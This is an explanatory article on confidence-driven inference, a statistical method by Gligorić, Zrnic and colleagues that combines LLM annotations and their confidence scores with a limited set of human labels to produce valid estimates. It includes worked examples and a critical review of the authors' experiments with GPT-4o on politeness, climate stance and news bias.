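# Tijana Zrnic and colleagues on drawing valid conclusions from uncertain LLM annotations

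## Why mostly correct LLM labels can still give a wrong answer

Confidence-driven inference is a statistical method for studies in which a large language model (LLM) labels a body of texts and researchers estimate something from the labels. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* proposed it in August 2024. The LLM labels every text and gives its confidence in each label, people label a much smaller number of texts, and a formula combines the two sets of labels into one estimate with a margin of error. Kristina Gligorić, Tijana Zrnic and Cinoo Lee contributed equally to the paper, which they wrote with Emmanuel Candès and Dan Jurafsky. All five were then at Stanford University. NAACL, a leading conference on natural language processing, published the paper in April 2025.

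Zrnic and colleagues had computational social science in mind, a field that studies people through large collections of text and other digital records. A typical study has two steps. *NLP for studying human behavior*, a lecture on the method by Gligorić, Lee and Zrnic, gives the example of whether air pollution lowers the happiness people express on social media. Someone first labels each post for its mood. The researchers then relate mood to the air quality where the writer lives, and publish that relation.

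Students, crowd workers or subject experts used to do the labelling, slowly and at some cost. An LLM can label any number of texts cheaply. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, reviewed 93 papers that test LLMs as labellers or advise on their use. Of these, 85 recommended LLM labelling, at least under some conditions, and only four mentioned that it could lead to false conclusions in the later analysis. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) reports a search of 2,143 papers from top journals that found 27 in which an LLM was prompted to measure a social concept. In 25 of these, the LLM labelled data, and the checks on its labels were limited and inconsistent.

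A few terms recur from here on. An LLM annotation is the label that an LLM gives to a text, such as "polite" or "left-leaning". A human annotation is the same kind of label from a person, or the pooled judgment of several people, and the method treats it as the truth. The target quantity is the number a study wants to learn about the texts: a share, an odds ratio, a regression coefficient. A confidence interval is a range that a procedure computes from data so as to contain the true value at a stated rate, say 95% of the time. Coverage is the rate at which the intervals do contain it over repeated trials. Bias, in the statistical sense, is the gap between the truth and what a procedure yields on average. (It has nothing to do with the political slant of a news article, though the two meet in the example below.)

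### An invented example

Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of the articles in a large news archive lean left, and samples 1,000 at random. Careful human readers would label 300 of them left-leaning, which matches the archive's true share of 30%. The researcher has no budget for readers, so they use an LLM.

| | Left-leaning (human) | Not left-leaning (human) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
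| Left-leaning (LLM) | 285 | 85 | 370 |
| Not left-leaning (LLM) | 15 | 615 | 630 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The LLM labels 900 of the 1,000 articles correctly, so it is 90% accurate, and it catches 95% of the left-leaning ones. According to Baumann and colleagues, papers that check LLM labels at all mostly stop at performance figures like these. But the LLM labels 370 articles left-leaning when only 300 are. The researcher therefore reports 37%, with a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.37 × 0.63 / 1,000), or about three percentage points. The true 30% is well outside the resulting 95% interval of about 34% to 40%.

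The formula for the margin accounts only for sampling error, the chance variation in the count from one set of 1,000 articles to another. It has no term for wrong labels. If the researcher has the LLM label 100,000 articles, sampling error falls and the interval shrinks to between 36.7% and 37.3%, but the bias is still seven points. Even with a better LLM that overstated the share by only half a point, an interval based on 100,000 articles would usually miss the true share.

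The answer was wrong because the mistakes did not cancel out. An LLM that missed 50 left-leaning articles and wrongly added 50 others would also be 90% accurate, but it would report exactly 30%. Accuracy counts mistakes without showing their direction. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, make the usual distinction between systematic error, which can mislead even in large samples, and random error, which mostly adds noise. But random error can also bias results. In their simulation, noise in the explanatory variable of a regression lowered the estimated slope to 0.29, when the true value was 0.50. Random errors in yes-or-no labels can also shift a simple percentage. If the LLM had flipped one label in ten at random, it would have missed 30 of the 300 left-leaning articles and wrongly added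 70 of the other 700, for a total of 34%.

Comparisons between groups can go wrong by more. Suppose half of the 1,000 articles come from national papers and half from local ones, with 150 left-leaning articles in each half. If all 85 wrong additions fall on the national papers and all 15 misses on the local ones, the LLM's labels put the left-leaning share at 47% for national papers and 27% for local ones. The labels are still 90% accurate overall, but they show a 20-point gap when the true share is 30% in both groups. In tests by Gligorić and colleagues, using LLM labels alone reversed the direction of an association.

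In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) simulated a regression with 90% accurate labels and found that intervals that should have contained the truth 95% of the time did so 40% of the time. They also estimated the shares of categories in real datasets, using labels from the language model Flan-UL2. On a misinformation dataset, the model labeled 77.6% of the texts correctly, and the intervals contained the true share in 0.6% of trials. On an emotion dataset, it labeled 70.3% correctly, but the intervals contained the truth in 67.2% of trials. The two results are not strictly comparable, since the emotion data had six categories and the misinformation data two, but nobody could have predicted the coverage from the accuracy. The datasets came from a benchmark whose creators had suggested that 70% accuracy might be enough for some lower-stakes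 or aggregate analyses. *Do We Really Even Need Data?* (2025) makes the same case beyond text, for research that substitutes an algorithm's predictions for measurements of any kind.

### Two earlier repairs

Zrnic had worked on the general problem before LLM labelling was common. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, a group at Berkeley that included Clara Fannjiang, Michael I. Jordan and Zrnic, considered a scientist who has a few trusted measurements and a great many machine predictions. To treat the predictions as measurements is cheap but can be wrong, and to ignore them is safe but wasteful. Their remedy is to use the trusted measurements to find out how far the predictions lead the estimate astray, and then to subtract that amount. For a share or an average, and with labels in place of predictions and measurements, the estimate is:

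average LLM label over the large set − average of (LLM label − human label) over the small set

Suppose that, in the invented example, the LLM labels 100,000 articles and people label 200 of them, chosen at random. Among those 200, the LLM will typically have wrongly included 17 articles and missed 3, making its count 14 too high, or seven percentage points. Subtracting seven points from the LLM's 37% gives 30%. The margin of error is now about 4.3 points because the correction relies on only 200 articles, but the researcher can defend the interval. The 200 human labels alone would have given a margin of 6.4 points, and people would have had to label about 440 articles to match the precision of the combined estimate. For averages, the correction is an old formula that survey statisticians call the difference estimator. Angelopoulos and colleagues extended the idea to medians, regression coefficients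 and other quantities, without assuming anything about how the predictions are made. In their tests on real data, intervals based on predictions alone missed the true value every time. The correction reduced the number of labels or measurements needed by varying amounts. Showing that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms took 189 human-labelled images, compared with 449 for the classical method, while a question about gene expression took 764 measurements, compared with 900.

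Political scientists developed the other repair, design-based supervised learning, for text. In Egami and colleagues' method, a researcher who holds the whole corpus chooses how to sample documents for experts to label, and therefore knows each document's chance of selection. A statistical model then learns to predict the expert label from the LLM label and whatever else is known about the document, and supplies a prediction for every document in the corpus. Where an expert label exists, the procedure adds the model's error, divided by the document's chance of selection. If the experts read 100 of 10,000 documents, each with the same chance of selection, each error is multiplied by 100 because each labeled document represents 100 in the corpus. The regression then runs on these corrected values. The guarantee requires only that the chances of selection are known and never zero, and it holds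 in large samples however biased the LLM is. With 100 expert labels, coverage on the misinformation dataset rose from 0.6% to 96.2%. The typical error of the estimate was 4.3 points, against 5.0 for the expert labels alone. On a toxicity dataset, where the LLM was right only 56.6% of the time, the typical errors were 4.9 and 5.0, so adding the LLM labels barely improved the estimate.

Both methods are now standard enough that Fang and colleagues point social scientists to free software for each. *Beyond Hard Labels*, a November 2026 paper that refines them, cites them as evidence that imperfect labels can support reliable conclusions "when anchored by human labels". But in their basic form, both have people label texts picked uniformly at random. In a 2026 lecture, *Bridging Human and LLM Annotations for Statistically Valid Computational Social Science*, Gligorić objects that this uses expert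 attention on trivial cases when the hard ones need it. Egami and colleagues had themselves named the best choice of documents as a question for later work. Very noisy LLM labels can also leave the researcher worse off than with human labels alone.

Zrnic had already helped develop partial answers to both difficulties. Active inference, a 2024 method by Zrnic and Candès, sends people more of the cases a model is likely to get wrong. Power tuning, which Zrnic developed with Anastasios Angelopoulos and John Duchi, gives predictions less weight when they are poor. Confidence-driven inference applies both methods to LLM labels. According to Boston University's short biography, *Tijana Zrnic*, Zrnic completed a doctorate at Berkeley in 2023 and a postdoctoral fellowship at Stanford, then became an assistant professor there alongside a technical post at Arena, a company that ranks AI models.

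### How far the authors trust LLM labels

Gligorić and colleagues don't assume that the LLM's labels are good. They want a confidence interval that is valid whatever the labels' quality. The interval gets narrower when the labels are good, and bad labels should at worst fail to help. They also reject any analysis that treats LLM labels as if people had produced them.

They also warn against fully replacing human annotators with LLMs, which they think could harm the economy and worsen the exploitation of human labour. More accurate models would not resolve this concern, since it is about work rather than statistics. They also warn about using LLMs in place of human participants, for instance to answer a survey. They see some promise in this for trying out questionnaires or filling in missing answers, but do not advocate it beyond the limits of their assumptions, because LLMs reflect the views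 of some demographic groups better than others and may repeat stereotypes. Finally, they caution against treating human annotations as definitive judgments, since reasonable annotators disagree.

In *AI-assisted approaches to data collection and inference*, a talk at Stanford in January 2025, Zrnic likewise presented AI as a guide to which data to collect, not as "a replacement for data collection". Zrnic's lecture with Gligorić and Lee states as a rule that "LLMs shouldn't replace real human data; they should complement it". Gligorić and colleagues also argue in the lecture that no valid conclusion is possible without any human labels, unless one assumes that the LLM is accurate.

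That last claim is a little too strong, because other assumptions can also make a correction possible. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) presents a correction that uses several imperfect labels for each text and no human labels. It works if the labellers' mistakes are independent of one another after accounting for certain known features of the texts. This condition is hard for LLMs to meet, because models trained on similar data may well mislabel the same texts.

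Zrnic's later work also needs no human data on the question being studied, only on earlier questions. Tan and Zrnic (2026), in *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability*, consider the case where an LLM invents the survey respondents. They do not want researchers to discard such data, but they reject "simply pretending that synthetic data is real data". Their procedure uses earlier questions that both real people and the LLM have answered, measures how far apart the answers were, and widens the interval for the new question accordingly. The new question must be exchangeable with the old ones, which roughly means there is no reason to think the LLM is more likely to fail on it. Tan and Zrnic tested the procedure on American voters' ratings of parties and social groups, using 33 comparisons from an earlier survey wave to measure the LLM's error. The intervals that treated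 the LLM's answers as real were too narrow and missed the real averages. The widened intervals contained those averages at about the intended rate of 85%.

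## How the method chooses human labels and corrects the LLM

The rule for choosing which texts people label comes from active inference. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, considered a researcher who has a model's prediction for every case, can afford to check only some of them, and may choose which. The idea of checking the cases where a model is least certain comes from active learning, a branch of machine learning that picks examples in order to train a better model. Zrnic and Candès wanted a better estimate instead. They worked out which choice of cases makes the estimate most precise, and how to compute a valid interval when the checked cases are no longer a plain random sample. In their experiments on survey, census and protein data, this could save more than 80% of the labels that a classical analysis would need. (The neuroscience theory of the same name is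 unrelated.)

Gligorić and colleagues replace the prediction model with an LLM, which needs no training for the task. They measure uncertainty with a number that the LLM outputs when prompted for it.

### From two prompts to a sampling plan

The procedure starts by prompting the LLM twice for each text. For politeness, the first prompt asks whether the text is polite and requests a single-letter answer, without giving any labelled examples. The second repeats the text and asks how likely it is, on a scale from 0 to 1, that the text is polite, or impolite if that was the first answer. This number is the LLM's verbalized confidence.

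A researcher could get a confidence score without the second prompt, because an LLM computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and some providers let users see the probability of the chosen letter. Gligorić and colleagues avoid these probabilities because reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, may make them overconfident. They follow Katherine Tian and colleagues, who found in 2023 that probabilities stated in words or digits matched accuracy better. Asking the LLM is also easier for researchers in other fields because it requires only ordinary access.

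An LLM is strictly calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right 80% of the time when it states 0.8. The method doesn't need strict calibration, because its next step translates the stated numbers into error rates. It would work well with an LLM that is right 60% of the time when it states 0.9 and 95% of the time when it states 0.95. But if an LLM stated 0.9 for every text, its confidence would give no guidance about which texts it is more likely to get wrong.

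People now label a first batch of texts. For each text, the researcher computes the squared error (Ĥ − H)², where Ĥ is the LLM's label and H is the human one. With yes-or-no labels coded as 1 and 0, this is 1 if the LLM was wrong and 0 if it was right. A small machine-learning model then learns to predict the error from the confidence score, so its output for a new text is an estimated chance that the LLM's label is wrong. Gligorić and colleagues used XGBoost, a program that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, with 2,000 trees of at most three levels and a step size of 0.001. With these settings, the model closes at most about 86% of the gap between its starting guess and the data, which helps keep its predictions away from the extremes.

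The first batch can be small. Baumann and colleagues, who rebuilt the method for their own tests, began with 25 human labels and made sure they included both classes. Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, draw the first batch of a related method uniformly at random and count it towards the total budget.

Each remaining text then gets a sampling probability, π, the chance that a person will label it. The method sets π in proportion to the square root of the predicted squared error, and scales the probabilities so that they add up to the number of human labels the researcher can afford. A separate random draw determines whether a person labels each text, so the number of human labels matches the budget only on average. With 1,000 texts and a probability of 0.2 for each, that number will usually fall between 175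 and 225.

Zrnic and Candès derived the square-root rule by asking which labeling probabilities π give the estimate the smallest variance for a fixed budget. Each text adds to the variance in proportion to its expected squared error divided by π. Sampling in proportion to the expected squared error itself gives texts that look easy so few labels that an occasional mistake among them gets too much weight when someone finds it. For an average, that rule is exactly as precise as uniform sampling, because both make the average of e/π equal to the average of e divided by b, where e is a text's expected squared error and b is the fraction of texts that people can label.

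For a regression coefficient, the rule includes a second factor: how much a text's label can affect that coefficient, given the text's other features. A text with an uncertain label is unlikely to be chosen for human labeling if the label could barely change the coefficient. A sampling plan tuned to one coefficient is therefore not the best plan for another, but the labels can be used for both as long as the researcher has recorded every π.

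As labels come in, the researcher refits the error model, say after every 50 or 100 texts, and recalculates the probabilities for the remaining texts. The statistics remain valid because each text's π depends only on labels that people gave before its turn.

### The estimate

For a share or an average, the estimate is:

θ̂ = (1/n) × Σ [ λĤᵢ + (Hᵢ − λĤᵢ) × ξᵢ/πᵢ ]

The sum runs over all n texts. For text i, Ĥᵢ is the LLM's label, Hᵢ is the human label, and πᵢ is the sampling probability. The indicator ξᵢ is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 if not, so Hᵢ drops out when it is unknown. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the LLM's labels count. It can stay at 1 for now.

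Each text enters the sum with its LLM label. If a person has labelled it too, the formula adds the human label minus the LLM label, multiplied by 1/π, where π is the probability that a person labels the text. Design-based supervised learning uses the same correction. Suppose the LLM labels a text polite (1), a person would label it impolite (0), and π = 0.25. The text contributes 1 if nobody checks it and 1 + (0 − 1) × 4 = −3 if somebody does. On average it contributes 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−3) = 0, which is the human label.

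The general argument takes two lines. For a given text the only random quantity is ξ, which equals 1 with probability π:

E[ξᵢ/πᵢ] = πᵢ/πᵢ = 1

E[λĤᵢ + (Hᵢ − λĤᵢ) × ξᵢ/πᵢ] = λĤᵢ + Hᵢ − λĤᵢ = Hᵢ

The LLM's label and π both cancel, so wrong labels and misleading confidence scores can make the estimate noisier but cannot bias it. Statisticians who study missing data call this estimator augmented inverse propensity weighting. When π is the same for every text and λ = 1, it is the prediction-powered estimate.

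To go beyond averages, Gligorić and colleagues use the fact that many statistics are the value of θ that minimizes an average loss. For a mean, the loss is the squared distance between θ and a label. Medians, linear regression and logistic regression have losses of their own. The method applies the same correction to the loss:

θ̂ = the θ that minimizes (1/n) × Σ [ λℓ̂ᵢ(θ) + (ℓᵢ(θ) − λℓ̂ᵢ(θ)) × ξᵢ/πᵢ ]

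where ℓᵢ is the loss for text i with the human label and ℓ̂ᵢ the loss with the LLM's label. The theory requires a convex loss, meaning one shaped like a bowl. An odds ratio is not itself the minimum of such a loss, but researchers can calculate it from shares that are, and carry the uncertainty over with a standard technique called the delta method. For these broader targets, the bias disappears in large samples and not at every sample size.

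The two formulas give the same mean when λ = 1. At other values they differ a little, because the ratios ξ/π average 1 in expectation but not necessarily in a given sample. The loss version is safer because, with λ = 0 and uniform sampling, it gives the plain average of the human labels, while the first formula divides their sum by the number of labels the researcher planned to collect rather than the number actually collected.

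The confidence interval is θ̂ ± z × (standard error), with z = 1.645 for 90% coverage. For a mean, the standard error is the standard deviation of the n bracketed terms divided by √n. Every labeling mistake that a person finds adds an outlier like the −3 above to these terms and widens the interval, whereas the naive margin in the news-archive example doesn't account for wrong labels.

### A worked example

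Suppose a researcher has 1,000 texts, half of which people would call polite, and can pay for 200 human labels. The LLM is confident about 800 texts and gets 5% of them wrong, or 40. It is unsure about the other 200 and gets 40% of them wrong, or 80. For λ = 1, Zrnic and Candès give the variance of the estimate as:

Var(θ̂) = (1/n) × ( Var(H) + E[(H − Ĥ)² × (1/π − 1)] )

The first part is the sampling error that would remain if people labelled all 1,000 texts. The second is the error added by relying on the LLM for most of them. With a true share of 50%, Var(H) is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

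Under uniform sampling, π is 0.2 for every text, so 1/π − 1 is 4. The LLM is wrong on 12% of all texts, so the variance is (0.25 + 0.12 × 4)/1,000 = 0.00073. The 200 human labels alone would give a variance of 0.25/200 = 0.00125. The effective sample size is 0.25/0.00073, or about 342. This is the number of human labels needed to get the same variance without the LLM.

The optimal plan makes each text's probability of getting a human label proportional to the square root of its group's error rate. The square roots are 0.224 for the confident texts and 0.632 for the unsure ones, so a budget of 200 labels gives probabilities of about 0.146 and 0.414. The variance is then (0.25 + 0.04 × 5.83 + 0.08 × 1.41)/1,000, or about 0.000596.

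| | π for confident / unsure texts | Expected human labels, confident / unsure | Variance | Effective sample size | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.2 / 0.2 | 160 / 40 | 0.00125 | 200 | 6.9 points |
| LLM labels added, uniform sampling | 0.2 / 0.2 | 160 / 40 | 0.00073 | 342 | 5.3 points |
| LLM labels added, optimal sampling | 0.146 / 0.414 | 117 / 83 | 0.000596 | 419 | 4.8 points |

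Most of the gain here comes from using the LLM's labels at all, and a smaller part comes from choosing well which texts people label. Even under the optimal plan, people label more high-confidence texts than low-confidence ones, because the high-confidence group is four times as large and contains a third of the LLM's mistakes. In practice, a researcher can only approximate this plan, because they have only estimates of the two error rates.

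### Choosing the weight on the LLM

So far λ has been 1, so very noisy LLM labels can make the estimate noisy too. Power tuning chooses the λ that minimizes the estimate's variance. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) introduced it for prediction-powered inference. For an average under uniform sampling, the best λ is roughly the covariance of the LLM and human labels divided by the variance of the LLM labels. This value falls towards 0 as the two sets of labels become unrelated. In simulations, the tuned estimate behaved as if λ were 1 when predictions were very accurate, and much like the classical estimate when they were very noisy. Between these extremes, it performed better than either the classical estimate or the one with λ fixed at 1.

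Tuning λ also helps in the worked example, assuming that half the texts in each group are polite and that the LLM's mistakes are equally common in both directions. Under uniform sampling, the best λ is 0.76, which raises the effective sample size from 342 to about 372. With sampling probabilities of 0.146 and 0.414, the best λ is 0.86, which raises it from 419 to about 437.

### What the guarantee covers

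Zrnic and Candès prove that the interval's coverage approaches the stated rate as the number of texts grows, whatever the quality of the LLM. If the researcher refits the error model while collecting labels, the proof also requires that the sampling rule eventually stabilize and that no single text dominate the total variance.

In their abstract, Gligorić and colleagues promise conclusions "no less accurate than if we only relied on human annotations". Power tuning ensures this only relative to human annotations collected under the same sampling rule. If that rule is poor, the result can be less accurate than one based on the same number of human labels drawn uniformly at random, as they acknowledge in the discussion section.

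In a variation on the worked example, suppose the LLM reports near-certainty about exactly the 200 texts that it often gets wrong, and the error model was trained on too few labels to detect this. These texts get a π of 0.02 and the other 800 get 0.245, so people label about 4 of the first group and 196 of the second. With the best λ, about 0.34, the effective sample size is 84. It would be 75 under the same sampling rule without any LLM labels, so the LLM's labels helped, as expected from the theory. But 200 human labels drawn uniformly would have given an effective sample size of 200. The interval would also be less trustworthy, because each of the roughly four labels from the first group has a weight of 50, and the large-sample theory is unreliable with so few labels.

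Zrnic and Candès guard against very small probabilities of a human label by averaging the sampling rule with a uniform one. They weight the two equally if there is no past data to set the mix. This limits the harm from small probabilities, but the mix can still do worse than uniform sampling. When Sfyraki and Wang (2026) reran one of the original survey experiments in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, they got slightly narrower intervals from uniform sampling than from the equal mix. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, later developed a way to choose the mix from the data.

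Power tuning also has a problem with small samples, because the researcher has to estimate λ from the human labels. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied this problem under uniform sampling. For normally distributed data and a very large set of predictions, they found that tuning beats human labels alone only if the correlation between predictions and true labels exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n here is the number of human labels. This threshold is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.07 for 200, so it is easy to meet in a study with hundreds of labels. Intervals can also be too narrow when the researcher uses the same few labels to choose λ and to compute the estimate. On protein data with good predictions, such intervals contained the truth 87% of the time with 20 labels, less often than classical intervals did. Splitting the labels and using one half to choose λ for the other corrected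 this.

### What the method assumes

The method assumes that the texts are independent draws from the population the study is about. If language has changed, an interval computed from old requests may be misleading about how politeness works now, even if it is valid for the period when they were written. If many posts come from the same author or conversation, they are not independent, and the interval will probably be too narrow.

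The researcher must also control which texts get human labels. Gligorić and colleagues note that this can be difficult in languages for which annotators are hard to find. The cancellation in the two-line proof works only if π is each text's actual chance of getting a human label. If annotators skip long or confusing texts, the recorded π is wrong for those texts, and the LLM's mistakes on them stay partly uncorrected.

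The last assumption is that the human label is the truth. If crowd workers paste the texts into an LLM, which Gligorić and colleagues mention as a risk, the procedure partly checks one LLM against another and can miss the mistakes they share. Even when annotators answer honestly, questions about politeness or offence may have no single right answer, and Mehrotra and colleagues object that corrections of this kind presuppose one. In the data they used, 18- to 29-year-olds gave the highest offensiveness rating to a comment mocking a women's studies degree, while most people over 50 gave it the lowest. For such a text, H depends on whom the researcher asks. An interval can have perfect coverage for the average judgment of one pool of annotators and still miss the average of another.

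## The authors' experiments on politeness, climate stance and political bias

Gligorić and colleagues tested the method on texts that people had already labelled in full. They hid the human labels, gave each method access to a limited number of them, and compared the resulting estimate with the one based on all the human labels. Most of the LLM annotations came from the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and a few came from older or smaller OpenAI models, so the scores date from 2024.

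### Three datasets, five target quantities

The largest dataset has 5,480 requests that users of Wikipedia and Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, made to one another. For *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors*, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues (2013) had five people rate each of 10,957 requests on a slider from very impolite to very polite. Gligorić and colleagues seem to have used only the most polite and least polite quarters from each site, since these add up to exactly 5,480. All five raters agreed on whether a request was polite in 37% to 62% of cases in these outer quarters, but in only 3% to 8% in the middle ones. The test therefore left out the requests that people find hardest to judge, and half of the rest were polite by construction.

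Two of the target quantities come from this dataset. Both are logistic regression coefficients, which measure how the odds that a request is polite change when it contains a hedge ("I suggest") or a first-person plural ("we", "our"). A program finds these words, so only politeness needs labelling. The coefficients describe associations. As Gligorić and colleagues note, measuring the effect of a hedge on perceived politeness would require comparing otherwise identical requests.

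The second dataset concerns global warming. Gligorić and colleagues describe it as 2,300 news headlines, but *Detecting Stance in Media on Global Warming* (Luo, Card and Jurafsky, 2020) describes it as 2,050 opinions extracted from the text of news articles. Eight people judged whether each opinion agreed with, disagreed with or was neutral toward the claim that global warming is a serious concern. Gligorić and colleagues estimate an odds ratio, which is the odds of agreement in texts that contain an affirming word such as "expert" or "proven", divided by the odds in texts that don't.

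The political bias experiment uses 2,000 news articles drawn at random from a 2020 dataset by Ramy Baly and colleagues, which labels each article left, centre or right. The goal is to estimate the share of articles that lean left and the share that lean right.

GPT-4o labelled everything without seeing any examples. Gligorić and colleagues compared confidence-driven inference with three alternatives:

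- Human only: people label texts chosen uniformly at random, and the LLM plays no part.
- LLM only: the researcher treats the LLM's labels as if people had produced them.
- Human plus LLM, non-adaptive: people label texts chosen uniformly at random, and the correction uses the LLM's labels at full weight (λ = 1).

Zrnic and colleagues ran 100 trials for each setting and aimed for 90% coverage. The trials differed only in which texts people labelled. For the LLM-only method, which uses no human labels, they resampled the texts instead.

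These trials treated the estimate from the full set of human labels as the true value, which makes coverage look slightly too good. The intervals account for randomness in which texts entered the dataset, but the full-data estimate comes from those same texts. If people label half the texts, a correct 90% interval based on human labels alone should contain the full-data estimate about 98% of the time. Coverage a few points above 90% therefore doesn't indicate a fault, and with 100 trials, chance can also shift coverage a few points either way.

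### Results with 500 human labels

The gain in the table is the increase in effective sample size over the 500 human labels alone.

| Target quantity | Gain, confidence-driven | Gain, non-adaptive | Coverage, confidence-driven | Coverage, non-adaptive | Coverage, LLM only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness: hedges | 30% | −17% | 95% | 89% | 52% |
| Politeness: first-person plurals | 319% | −8% | 94% | 94% | 69% |
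| Climate stance: odds ratio | 103% | 14% | 96% | 96% | 0% |
| Share of left-leaning articles | 30% | 21% | 97% | 94% | 2% |
| Share of right-leaning articles | 64% | 61% | 91% | 95% | 90% |

A gain of 30% makes 500 human labels as informative as 650 and narrows the interval by about 12%. A gain of 319% makes them as informative as nearly 2,100 and roughly halves the interval. Gligorić and colleagues calculated these gains from each method's estimated variance, not its actual errors, so the coverage figures are needed to check that the narrower intervals still contain the true value as often as they should.

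In the abstract, Gligorić and colleagues say the method cut the number of human labels needed by over 25% in each of the three settings. In the body of the paper, they report "at least 25%" for all five targets, based on the number of human labels needed for an effective sample size of 1,000. That took about 750 labels for the left-leaning share, the worst case, and about 250 for first-person plurals. The 25% figure slightly overstates the savings, because two of the five targets had gains in effective sample size of only 30%. A gain of that size makes 500 human labels equivalent to 650, a saving of 23%. With 1,000 human labels, the effective sample size for the left-leaning share was about 1,250, a saving of 20%.

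The LLM-only intervals failed for four of the five targets. The exception was the share of right-leaning articles, which a researcher would have had little way to predict. The same labels gave 90% coverage for the right-leaning share and 2% for the left-leaning one. Since the left, centre and right shares must add up to 100%, GPT-4o's mistakes on right-leaning articles must have roughly cancelled out, while its mistakes between left and centre did not.

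The non-adaptive method had good coverage throughout, but for politeness it was less precise than using human labels alone. GPT-4o's agreement with the human politeness labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.39. Kappa is 0 when labels agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they agree completely. With half the requests polite, a kappa of 0.39 means about 70% of GPT-4o's labels were right. By comparison, a classifier that Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues trained on labelled requests in 2013 got 78% right on Stack Exchange and 84% on Wikipedia.

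An error rate of 30% is too high for LLM labels to help at full weight. If the target were the share of polite requests, the variance formula from the worked example would give 0.25 + e × (1/π − 1) per text, where e is the LLM's error rate. Human labels alone give the same expression with 0.25 in place of e, so the LLM labels increase the variance once more than a quarter of them are wrong. With 500 human labels and GPT-4o's error rate, the formula gives a loss of 17%, the same as the reported loss for hedges.

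### High agreement and the wrong sign

GPT-4o's labels matched people's most closely on climate stance, with a kappa of 0.57, compared with 0.43 for political bias and 0.39 for politeness. Luo and colleagues' human annotators did not agree with one another much more closely, scoring 0.54 to 0.64 on a similar scale that also allows for chance. A researcher who validated the LLM in the usual way would probably have trusted it more on climate stance than on the other two tasks.

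Yet the LLM-only odds ratio was on the wrong side of 1. GPT-4o labeled texts with affirming words as agreeing that global warming is a serious concern more often than texts without them, while human annotators did so less often. None of the 100 LLM-only intervals contained the full-data value.

A few mistakes can distort a comparison if they fall unevenly between the groups, as with the national and local papers in the news-archive example. Suppose people label 30 of 100 texts with affirming words as agreeing, and 40 of 100 texts without them. The odds ratio is (30/70) / (40/60), or 0.64. If an LLM wrongly adds 10 agreeing texts to the first group and misses 5 in the second, the odds ratio becomes (40/60) / (35/65), or 1.24, reversing the association even though 92.5% of the labels are right. Perhaps GPT-4o took words like "expert" and "proven" as signs of agreement, but Gligorić and colleagues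 did not look into the cause.

Both methods that used human labels to correct the LLM had 96% coverage on this task. The confidence scores were therefore not needed to restore coverage and could only make the interval narrower.

### Other models, prompts and scales

Gligorić and colleagues repeated all five tasks with the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5, an older model. With 500 human labels, the gains were 32% for hedges, 321% for first-person plurals, 83% for the odds ratio, 17% for the left-leaning share and 23% for the right-leaning share. Coverage was between 92% and 97%. The non-adaptive method lost precision on three of the five tasks. With GPT-3.5 labels alone, coverage was between 0% and 67%. It was 11% for the right-leaning share, where GPT-4o had reached 90%.

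They also varied how they collected the politeness labels, this time with 1,100 human labels. One run used the smaller model GPT-4o-mini, another put ten labelled examples in the prompt, and a third asked for a rating from 1 to 7 instead of a yes or no.

| LLM annotations | Kappa | Gain, confidence-driven | Gain, non-adaptive | Coverage, LLM only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no examples | 0.39 | 248% | −10% | 71% |
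| GPT-4o-mini | 0.56 | 266% | 24% | 90% |
| GPT-4o, ten examples | 0.45 | 251% | 3% | 82% |
| GPT-4o, seven-point scale | 0.21 | 240% | −27% | 26% |

These runs are labeled as hedges in the paper's caption, but the numbers fit first-person plurals much better. In the main results, hedges had a gain of 30% and LLM-only coverage of 52%, while first-person plurals had a gain of 319% and coverage of 69%.

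The smaller model did better than the larger one, and changing the answer scale cut kappa by almost half. Confidence-driven coverage was 99% or 100% in all four runs. Gligorić and colleagues conclude that the method's advantage is robust to such choices, and the table supports this. But the gain barely changed even though label quality varied a great deal, which would be odd if the gain came mainly from the LLM.

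### Where the gains came from

The non-adaptive method is a simpler version of the one that Egami and colleagues studied, although Gligorić and colleagues present it as the same. It leaves out the model that Egami and colleagues train on the human labels, which can reduce a poor LLM's influence much as power tuning does, and it gives every document the same chance of a human label. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how confidence-driven inference would have done against Egami and colleagues' method.

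The comparison also changes two things at once, because confidence-driven inference both uses the LLM's confidence to guide sampling and tunes λ. The published tables don't include uniform sampling with a tuned λ, which would separate their effects. What follows is therefore an interpretation of those tables, not a result that Gligorić and colleagues report.

For hedges, the variance formula gives a rough estimate of how much power tuning contributed. If GPT-4o's politeness mistakes were equally common in both directions, power tuning alone would have turned the 17% loss into a gain of about 16%, around two-thirds of the way to the reported 30%. For the two political shares, power tuning and confidence together added only 9 and 3 percentage points to the non-adaptive method's gains.

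The 319% for first-person plurals probably has another source. For regression coefficients, the sampling rule also gives priority to texts whose labels affect the coefficient most. Suppose one request in ten contains a first-person plural. A uniform sample of 500 would include about 50 of them and 450 others, and the coefficient would be imprecise because the first group is small. If the LLM were equally likely to be wrong in both groups, the rule would select about 250 from each. When the two groups are about equally polite, this reduces the variance from a multiple of 1/50 + 1/450 to the same multiple of 1/250 + 1/250. That is a gain of 178% without any LLM labels, and the gain would be larger for rarer words.

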